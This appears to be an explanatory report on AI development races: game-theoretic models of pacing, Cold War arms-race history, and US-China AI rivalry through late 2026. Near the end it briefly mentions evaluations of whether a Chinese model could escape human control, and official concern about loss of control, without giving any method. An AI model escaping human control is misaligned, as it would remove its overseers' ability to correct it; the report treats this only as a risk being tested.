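A firm's profit grows at a rate α for its own progress at full speed and shrinks at a rate β for its rival's. Take α = 0.10 and β = 0.06 a year, so that when both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows by 4% a year. Let *g* be 0.5 and the discount rate *r* be 0.10, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Measured in years of current profit, the two patterns are worth

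pacing together: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

racing together: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.06 + λ).

If both firms pace, each gives up half of its 4% growth and avoids the hazard, λ. Pacing is therefore better for both when λ is above 2% a year, and equal to not pacing when λ is exactly 2%.

That is not enough to make pacing an equilibrium. If the hazard is 3% and each firm must choose its speed permanently, the values are as follows, with A's first.

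| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 12.5, 12.5 | 7.1, 16.7 |
| **A races** | 16.7, 7.1 | 11.1, 11.1 |

If the choice between racing and pacing were permanent, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both developers would race. Pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model only because developers can change course. If A starts racing, B sees it and races too, so A never builds a lead. A then gets 11.1 instead of the 16.7 it would get from racing alone, which is less than the 12.5 it gets if both keep pacing.

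Even with instant responses, racing is also an equilibrium at a hazard of 3%. If B will race no matter what, A loses half of its own 10% growth by dropping to half speed, which is 5 points a year, to avoid a 3% hazard. (It avoids the hazard only if it is ahead. Otherwise B's model is the dangerous one, and A can do nothing about it by slowing down.)

This gives three regions. Below 2%, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain permanent pacing. Between 2% and 5%, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 5%, which is (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing all the time is not, because a firm with a lead would slow down even against a rival that never did. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, to 0.4% and 1% at *g* = 0.9.

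The firms may also act too late. If both are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing models stay dangerous during the pause. In the example with a 3% hazard, both would accept a pause of up to about 2.6 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would prefer to keep racing.

### When developers can't see each other's models

Developers don't see each other's unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then gain a lead before its rival finds out, and the rival responds too late to erase it.

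With a hazard of 3%, their formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to 4.8 years. But the example uses yearly growth rates that are very low for an AI company. If the same rates applied per month, the limit would be 4.8 months. Pacing is also much more fragile when it is only slightly better than racing. At a hazard of 2.2%, with yearly rates, a lag of more than ten months breaks it. At hazards above 5%, the lag makes no difference.

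In this version, hidden models are harmless until release and don't speed up research, but either assumption could be wrong for AI. A developer that used a hidden model to build the next one could gain a much larger lead than the formula allows.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such an evaluator can currently report. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

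The conclusions alone were still useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because the evaluator estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Competitors could therefore learn that Anthropic had sped up without learning how. But the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and an estimate that imprecise would make it hard to catch a developer that was going slightly faster than it had promised.

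It also matters whether developers can see each other stop. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms can stop development but can't restart it, and the danger ends only when both have stopped.

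If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm would prefer to stop if its rival also stopped. It can safely stop first, because the rival faces the same choice and will stop as soon as it sees that the firm has. But if each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the first to stop loses profits and remains in danger while the other continues. Each would rather stop second, and if the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

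Doubts about a rival's character have a similar effect. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both keep going. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, getting news about the rival faster doesn't always help, because it can make waiting for proof that the other has stopped more attractive than stopping at the same time.

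### Is the extra speed worth its risk?

Even if competition speeds up AI, one can doubt that developers should slow down. A catastrophe would ruin them too, so they already have a strong reason to be careful. The public would gain from better AI sooner, and export controls and other regulations may already be slowing progress more than they should. On this view, the best pace for developers is close to the best pace for everyone.

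Developers usually keep only part of the benefit they create and bear only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that a single developer deciding when to release a product will still act in society's interest if the two shares are equal. Suppose a developer earns 20 from a product that also gives its customers 80 more than they pay for it. The developer keeps a fifth of the total benefit, so it would need to bear a fifth of any harm. If it bears less, as it probably would in a very large catastrophe, it releases the product too early. Competition can make developers release too early even when the shares are equal.

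On the sceptical view, if developers really wanted to slow down together and only competition stopped them, they should be asking for limits that bind everyone. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something close to this. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. In September Amodei called for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

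This counts against the sceptics, but not decisively. Employees don't set company policy, and they asked only for the ability to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who think government intervention would mainly protect established companies' profits. A company might ask for rules because it is trapped in a race or because it wants protection from newcomers. If the largest developers supported limits that applied only to them, that would be harder to explain as self-protection.

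In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the sceptics would be right if the hazard were low enough that both firms do better by racing. That threshold depends on the benefits of progress. If racing together raised profits by 8% a year instead of 4%, pacing would be worthwhile only above a hazard of 4%. Those profits exclude what customers gain from better AI, and the firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits.

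Gan's results allow a rough comparison of risk and benefit for society as a whole. The table shows how much the chance of getting through the takeoff would improve if all three developers, starting from full speed, delayed by one month.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Improvement from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.63% |
| 5% | 0.31% |

If a full-speed takeoff carries a 5% risk, the first month of delay is worthwhile only if waiting loses less than about 4% a year of everything that advanced AI would bring. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these aren't specifically for a full-speed takeoff. At those levels, whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much a person thinks waiting would lose. Someone hoping for a cure within their lifetime may put the loss well above 4% a year, while someone who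 cares as much about later generations may put it close to zero. At a 25% risk, a person who opposed even a month's delay would have to believe that waiting loses about a fifth of AI's value each year.

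## What did the Cold War arms race do to the pace and safety of weapons work?

Firms in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's models lose profit when a rival pulls ahead, but a state that falls behind an enemy may lose a war. The best-documented race with such stakes is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted from the 1940s to the late 1980s. Rivalry made both countries build weapons faster, sometimes in response to enemy weapons that did not exist, and both governments accepted dangers they understood.

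### Why states find it hard to hold back

Two software companies can both benefit from doubling their sales, but two countries that both double their missiles have spent the money and are probably no safer, because military strength depends mostly on how one arsenal compares with the other. Courts can enforce contracts between companies, but they cannot make a great power keep a treaty. Conquest can also do more lasting harm to a country, which may never recover its independence, than bankruptcy does to a company's staff, who can find other jobs.

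Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adds that governments cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. His main subject is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain feared an invasion.

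The dilemma is worse for a state that would suffer badly if it held back and its rival did not. Americans disagreed about how badly their country would suffer when they debated whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Jervis writes that opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union get one first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". President Truman sided with the supporters. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by Truman's last year in office it had 720 atomic bombs, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020).

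Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking forces. A country can answer a rival's extra $10 billion with $5 billion, and the rival can answer that with $2.5 billion, so the total extra spending never exceeds $20 billion. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, each response is larger than the last. The advantage also matters in a crisis, because a country that would do much better by striking first has a reason not to wait.

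The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can arm themselves without alarming each other, and they can recognize an aggressor by the weapons it buys.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Arming still alarms others, but all can often be fairly secure |
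| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

Jervis argues that for most of history, defense had the advantage, but states could not tell whether their rivals were preparing to attack or to defend themselves. Before 1914, European leaders had the same difficulty and also wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, which brought Europe close to the most dangerous of the four cases he describes.

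Nuclear weapons can have the same effect as a strong defence, even though nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack. If a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack, it can destroy the attacker in return, so attacking makes no sense. Missiles hidden in submarines would survive, but in the 1950s the United States relied on bombers parked at known airfields, which a few well-aimed missiles might have destroyed.

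### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had already described arms races mathematically between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are two countries' yearly spending on arms, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*.

The left-hand side of the first equation is how fast the first country's spending grows. It grows faster when the rival spends more (*a* measures how strongly the country reacts) and more slowly when its own spending is already a burden (*m* measures this effect). The last term, *g*, stands for grievances or ambitions that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. *b*, *n* and *h* are the corresponding terms for the second country.

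Spending settles at a stable level if

*mn* > *ab*.

If the rival permanently spends $1 billion more, the first country eventually spends *a*/*m* billion more, and the rival responds to each extra billion with *b*/*n* billion of its own. The condition is that the product of these two ratios is less than 1, so each round of reactions is smaller than the one before. One country can overreact without causing a runaway race if the other underreacts enough.

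Take *a* = *b* = 0.1, *m* = *n* = 0.2 and *g* = *h* = 10, with spending in billions of dollars and time in years. Then *mn* is 0.04 and *ab* is 0.01, so the race is stable. Swapping the first two values, so that *a* = *b* = 0.2 and *m* = *n* = 0.1, makes it unstable. If both countries start from nothing, each spends:

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable race | $63bn | $86bn | $95bn |
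| Unstable race | $172bn | $639bn | $1,909bn |

The stable race levels off at $100 billion. The unstable race keeps growing, but it could still reverse if the two countries became friendlier. With *g* and *h* at −10 instead of 10, both countries would disarm if each started below $100 billion and race if each started above it.

Jervis thinks the theory fits the years before 1914 well. But the theory assumes that each country knows what the other is spending. If the first country in the stable race believes its rival spends twice as much as it really does, the first country's spending settles at $200 billion instead of $100 billion, and the rival responds by raising its own to $150 billion. If the first country overestimates by a factor of four or more, the race never settles.

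### The missile gap

American analysts made a larger error in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Analysts later calculated that about 100 Soviet missiles could destroy almost all American bomber bases.

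*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of declassified documents and histories from the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on the origin of the estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, the analysts in effect changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

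The CIA's once-secret history in the same collection compares a later estimate, approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| | Actual launchers | Main estimate | Air force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Soviet secrecy made the error possible, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. The government had actually decided to deploy only a few of its first model and wait for a better one, because the first was so bulky and awkward to fuel. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

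It was also hard to prove that the missiles weren't there. One CIA analyst worked out that the predicted force would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been in the areas they hadn't covered. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because he had asked what became of the Soviet bombers that were predicted earlier but never appeared. He couldn't explain his doubts to Congress without revealing the U-2, and the senators who attacked him had mostly heard the air force's figures.

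The United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. It deployed its first intercontinental missiles in 1959, and Bird and Bird think the missile gap was probably in its favour from then on.

Satellites settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the CORONA programme brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the air force dissented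 and forecast 250. The true figure for mid-1963 was 91.

### What haste and secrecy did to safety

Fear of a surprise attack led the United States Air Force to keep some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 a B-52 on one of these flights broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1968 another B-52 crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the air force ended the flights.

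The Soviet Union hurried to replace its unwieldy first missile. On 24 October 1960, a new model exploded on the launch pad in Kazakhstan. The crew had been repairing it with its fuel tanks full, under pressure to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. According to Bird and Bird's collection, the CIA later heard from secret sources that the explosion had killed or injured hundreds. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, was among the dead, but Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash.

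Launches resumed about three months later. The September 1961 estimate records 26 attempts to launch new types of rocket that year. Only about half succeeded, compared with 12 out of 13 for the older type. New rockets often fail, so the failures alone don't prove that the Soviet Union was going too fast.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before it knows how to use it safely. In the model, a state that is behind takes the largest risks when it is close enough to have a chance of winning and strongly dislikes the idea of its rival winning. The Soviet missile programme of 1960 fits this pattern fairly well, although its explosion that year harmed only the Soviet side, and the model deals with disasters that harm both.

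A false warning of attack could have harmed both countries. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. A country that expected its missiles to survive an attack could wait and check such a report, but one that feared losing them had only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

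Stafford and colleagues also mention several escapes of pathogens from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. The most notorious was in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, because a treaty it had signed in 1972 banned such weapons. Because of this secrecy, doctors in the city did not know what had happened, and foreign scientists could not learn from the accident.

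It is hard to know how many of these accidents would have happened without the rivalry, because accidents happen in peacetime too. The risks that leaders knowingly accepted are clearer evidence of its effect. Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, because they might be unable to reach him in time. Stafford and colleagues note that he knew this could let "something foolish down the chain of command" start a nuclear war. Because he kept the decision secret, it could not have deterred an invasion and could only have helped to win the war that followed.

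None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion or a war, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 2% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of getting through 40 years without one.

### Did each side simply react to the other?

The simplest account of the arms race is that each side armed because the other did, so either could have slowed the race by holding back. In Richardson's equations, *a* and *b* would then be large, and *g* and *h* small. The missile gap only partly supports this account, because the Americans were reacting to missiles that didn't exist, and some of them had reasons to believe in those missiles.

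The armed services drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In August 1960 air force intelligence expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the army and navy expected 200. A large Soviet force would justify more bombers and missiles for the air force and leave less money for the other two services. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, worked for the company that made the Atlas missile. Symington hoped to become president and, Kaplan writes, saw a potential scandal that he could use.

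However, self-interest explains only part of the error. The CIA had no missile budget to protect, but its estimate was still far too high. The army and navy's estimate of about 50 launchers by mid-1961 was also far too high, as there were actually four.

The American build-up also continued after the gap had disappeared. In December 1963, Gordon, the president's budget director, advised in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* that the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved would virtually meet the goal of "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union, even on pessimistic assumptions. He still accepted a plan for 1,200 by 1969 and asked only for a slightly slower build-up. The government eventually stopped at 1,000, according to the planning memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*. Domestic pressure is one explanation for the continued build-up. Another is that missiles take years to build,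 so planners were preparing for the Soviet force they expected later in the decade.

The Soviet Union did go on to build a large missile force. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put it at 205 to 235 intercontinental launchers by mid-1964, up from four in mid-1961. But the Soviet Union had probably begun to develop its second-generation missiles by about 1958, before the United States had deployed any. That timing weakens the case that the imaginary missile gap led to an American build-up, which then led to the Soviet one. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts found no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, though they thought it was far from willing to accept inferiority.

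Wohlstetter (1974) disputes the idea that the United States kept exaggerating the Soviet threat and then overreacting to it. He compared 51 forecasts by American defence secretaries with what the Soviet Union later deployed. It exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of the range in 42. (Wohlstetter had himself been one of the strategists whose warnings in the late 1950s relied on the inflated estimates.)

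The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* goes further and concludes that history disproves the whole idea of action and reaction. The institute has a stake in the answer because it is defending current American plans to modernise nuclear weapons against the charge that they will start a new race. Wohlstetter's figures don't support such a strong conclusion. They show that the United States underestimated the Soviet build-up, but American actions could still have provoked that build-up.

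A weapons programme can also continue after the rival that prompted it is defeated. Stafford and colleagues say that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Nazi Germany was building one. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, but the United States, still at war with Japan, continued the work.

### What slowed the race

Better information helped first. After September 1961, American planners had a realistic count of Soviet missiles, which Bird and Bird say gave them a new basis for deciding what to buy. Submarines also helped. Jervis points out that because one country's submarine missiles could not easily destroy the other's, neither needed to respond when the other built more.

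The 1963 test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did less to slow the arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the treaty allowed underground tests, and all three continued them.

In 1972 the two superpowers concluded an interim agreement that froze their missile forces and an Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that limited defences against missiles, according to James Cameron, a historian of the negotiations. Defences were a concern because a country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to attack first. Its rival would also build more missiles to get through. American analysts had warned in 1963 that missile defence might become the largest new Soviet programme, and the United States developed missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm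 such defences.

The freeze limited missiles but not the number of warheads on each, and by 1972 the United States was far ahead in warheads, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. Extra warheads made attack more attractive. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its underground silo, an attacker with one warhead on each missile must use two missiles to destroy one. With three warheads on each, two missiles can destroy three. A second agreement, signed in 1979, also aimed to freeze the competition, but the United States never ratified it, and the two countries' combined warhead stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

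The agreements of 1972 were possible because each side could check them by satellite without letting inspectors in. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The treaty that banned biological weapons, signed the same year, had no system of inspection, and a satellite cannot tell what a laboratory is making. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. (Satellites have a similar limitation with AI, since they can photograph a data centre but not show what its computers are doing.)

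Arms control did not end the rivalry either. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of its leading theorists, complained in 1985 that it had "gone off the tracks". He thought its purpose was strategic stability, a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the American and Soviet governments used rival definitions of stability to promote their negotiating aims, and that the Reagan administration used its definition to justify new American weapons.

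The large cuts came only as relations improved. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and for the first time they let each other's inspectors visit missile sites to check. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, they signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces.

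## How does rivalry between the United States and China change the pace of AI?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI, and each government wants its own country to lead. A government that fears falling behind may spend more on AI, speed up permits and relax rules, all of which make development faster. It may also block exports to its rival and keep research secret, which slows the rival and sometimes its own researchers too.

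So far the rivalry seems to have sped up American developers and slowed Chinese ones. Because American developers lead the field, it has probably brought more capable AI sooner. The American government has contributed more by resisting attempts to slow research than by funding it.

### Public money, permits and rules

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But companies and their investors still pay for almost all frontier development.

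Military contracts are also small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Military demand may have more influence through politics, because a government that relies on AI companies' models has its own reasons to want the next ones soon. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that American AI companies have become central to the government's national security work, despite a public conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in 2026.

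Permits could matter more than either, because developers can't use chips without buildings and electricity. The White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, and on the same day Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. However, local governments control much of the permitting. By September 2026 many communities were trying to block data centres and politicians of both parties were avoiding the subject, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

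The administration also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with foreign adversaries. It is hard to say how many months these steps have saved developers, since the United States had few binding rules on frontier AI to remove. Their larger effect is probably to block rules that would otherwise have passed.

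### Chip controls and secrecy

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A developer with fewer chips can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the controls had already made it harder for China to produce advanced AI chips in quantity. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in saying this. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had already told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

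The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up. In August 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) put China about a year behind on public benchmarks. Epoch AI more recently put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about four months behind. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and both leave out models that American developers have not released. Chinese developers might have caught up faster if they had had more chips.

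The controls have had limited effect partly because Chinese companies can get around them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the previous limit, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

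The controls may even speed China up in the long run. According to Werner, China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and by putting $47.5 billion into a third national fund for its chip industry. If that industry succeeds, China will depend less on American chips than it would have without the controls.

Secrecy also slows followers more than leaders. Anthropic and the American government accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In a paper on how competition with China might look in 2028, Anthropic urges policymakers to disrupt this copying as well as tighten the chip controls. Werner thinks that protecting models from Chinese spies would probably require security on the level of top-secret government work. That would slow the leader too, because researchers would need clearances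 and couldn't discuss results with colleagues elsewhere.

### The dispute of September 2026

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he argued that developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). The next day he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

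Trump rejected the idea within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On Monday he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", as Chitwood (2026) reports in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some safety measures", but not if America would lose its "edge in the global competition".

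The companies had helped popularize this argument. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) notes that the industry had used it for years to keep regulation away. Amodei co-wrote The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which called for strong export controls and told the incoming administration that it could give the country "a historic advantage". Two months later, Anthropic asked the White House for government testing of models for national security risks and tighter chip controls, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

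Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether it should use any of its lead to allow more time for safety. How much time is available depends on how Chinese developers make progress.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If they drop to half speed while Chinese developers carry on at full speed, the lead disappears after a year. The Americans make six months of progress in that year, so they gain six extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would also gain them six months, but would use up the lead in half the time.

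Followers also make progress by copying, so they may slow down when the leader does. If half of Chinese developers' speed comes from following the American frontier, they would slow to three-quarters speed when American developers slow to half speed. The lead would then last two years and give American developers twelve extra months. If chip controls caused a shortage that held Chinese developers to 80% of full speed, American developers could slow to 80% indefinitely and keep their whole lead.

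This helps explain why Amodei asked for a slowdown and for tougher chip controls in the same essay. He had earlier told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage" there would be "basically nothing" to stop either from pushing on. The plan's weakness is that it works only if China accepts being held back or can't do anything about it.

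### Beijing's answer

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan also quotes three Chinese researchers whom the state-backed newspaper Global Times gathered to respond. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet asks for restrictions to slow China down. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

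Neither statement addressed whether AI is advancing too fast to be safe. Leicht and Singer think that Beijing was mostly reacting to the prospect of containment, and that its position may change if Chinese companies' models start to show signs of catastrophic risk. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments weren't enthusiastic either and said that halting AI was not an option.

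Trump's refusal mattered because the companies can't easily agree on a slowdown by themselves. Leicht and Singer explain that the companies would need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and to stop any of them from breaking the agreement. Some people think the president could also use antitrust law to block an agreement. China was only one obstacle. The companies also had not settled what counted as a slower pace, and Congress was divided, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

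The White House accord at the end of September set no limit on the speed of AI development, roughly as one would expect from a government that accepts some of the dangers but fears losing its lead. In November Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should be "always under human control". Neither side gave details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

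### What China is doing

China has treated AI as a national priority since at least 2017, when its government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans focus on using AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative that aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with models some way behind the frontier.

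Chinese companies have also released many of their best models as open weights, and Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). A state secretly racing to build a decisive weapon probably wouldn't let its rival download its best models. But openness also suits a country that is behind, because it gains users and gives up little when better models exist elsewhere. China might release fewer models openly if it took the lead, and Alibaba already keeps the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

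On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, and would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The rules would therefore do little to slow the spread of today's open models, but would let Beijing hold back later ones.

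Safety has become more prominent in Chinese industry. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. But in the autumn Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot weakened a new model's hacking abilities, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its own new model in stages.

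Some of these measures set a developer back more than others in a race. A developer can write a report alongside its other work, but a staged release takes time, and a model with weaker hacking abilities is less useful to some customers. A few months of such choices are some evidence that at least one Chinese company would give up something for safety, but they don't show that Chinese developers would slow down much for it.

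The government is moving in the same direction. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, lists loss of control as a risk. Even the Global Times editorial that accused Amodei of using a "Cold War playbook" warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control". Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

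### Is the race partly a story?

Some researchers think talk of a race helps create one. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even before a real race existed. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that American policy that assumed it was could start such a race.

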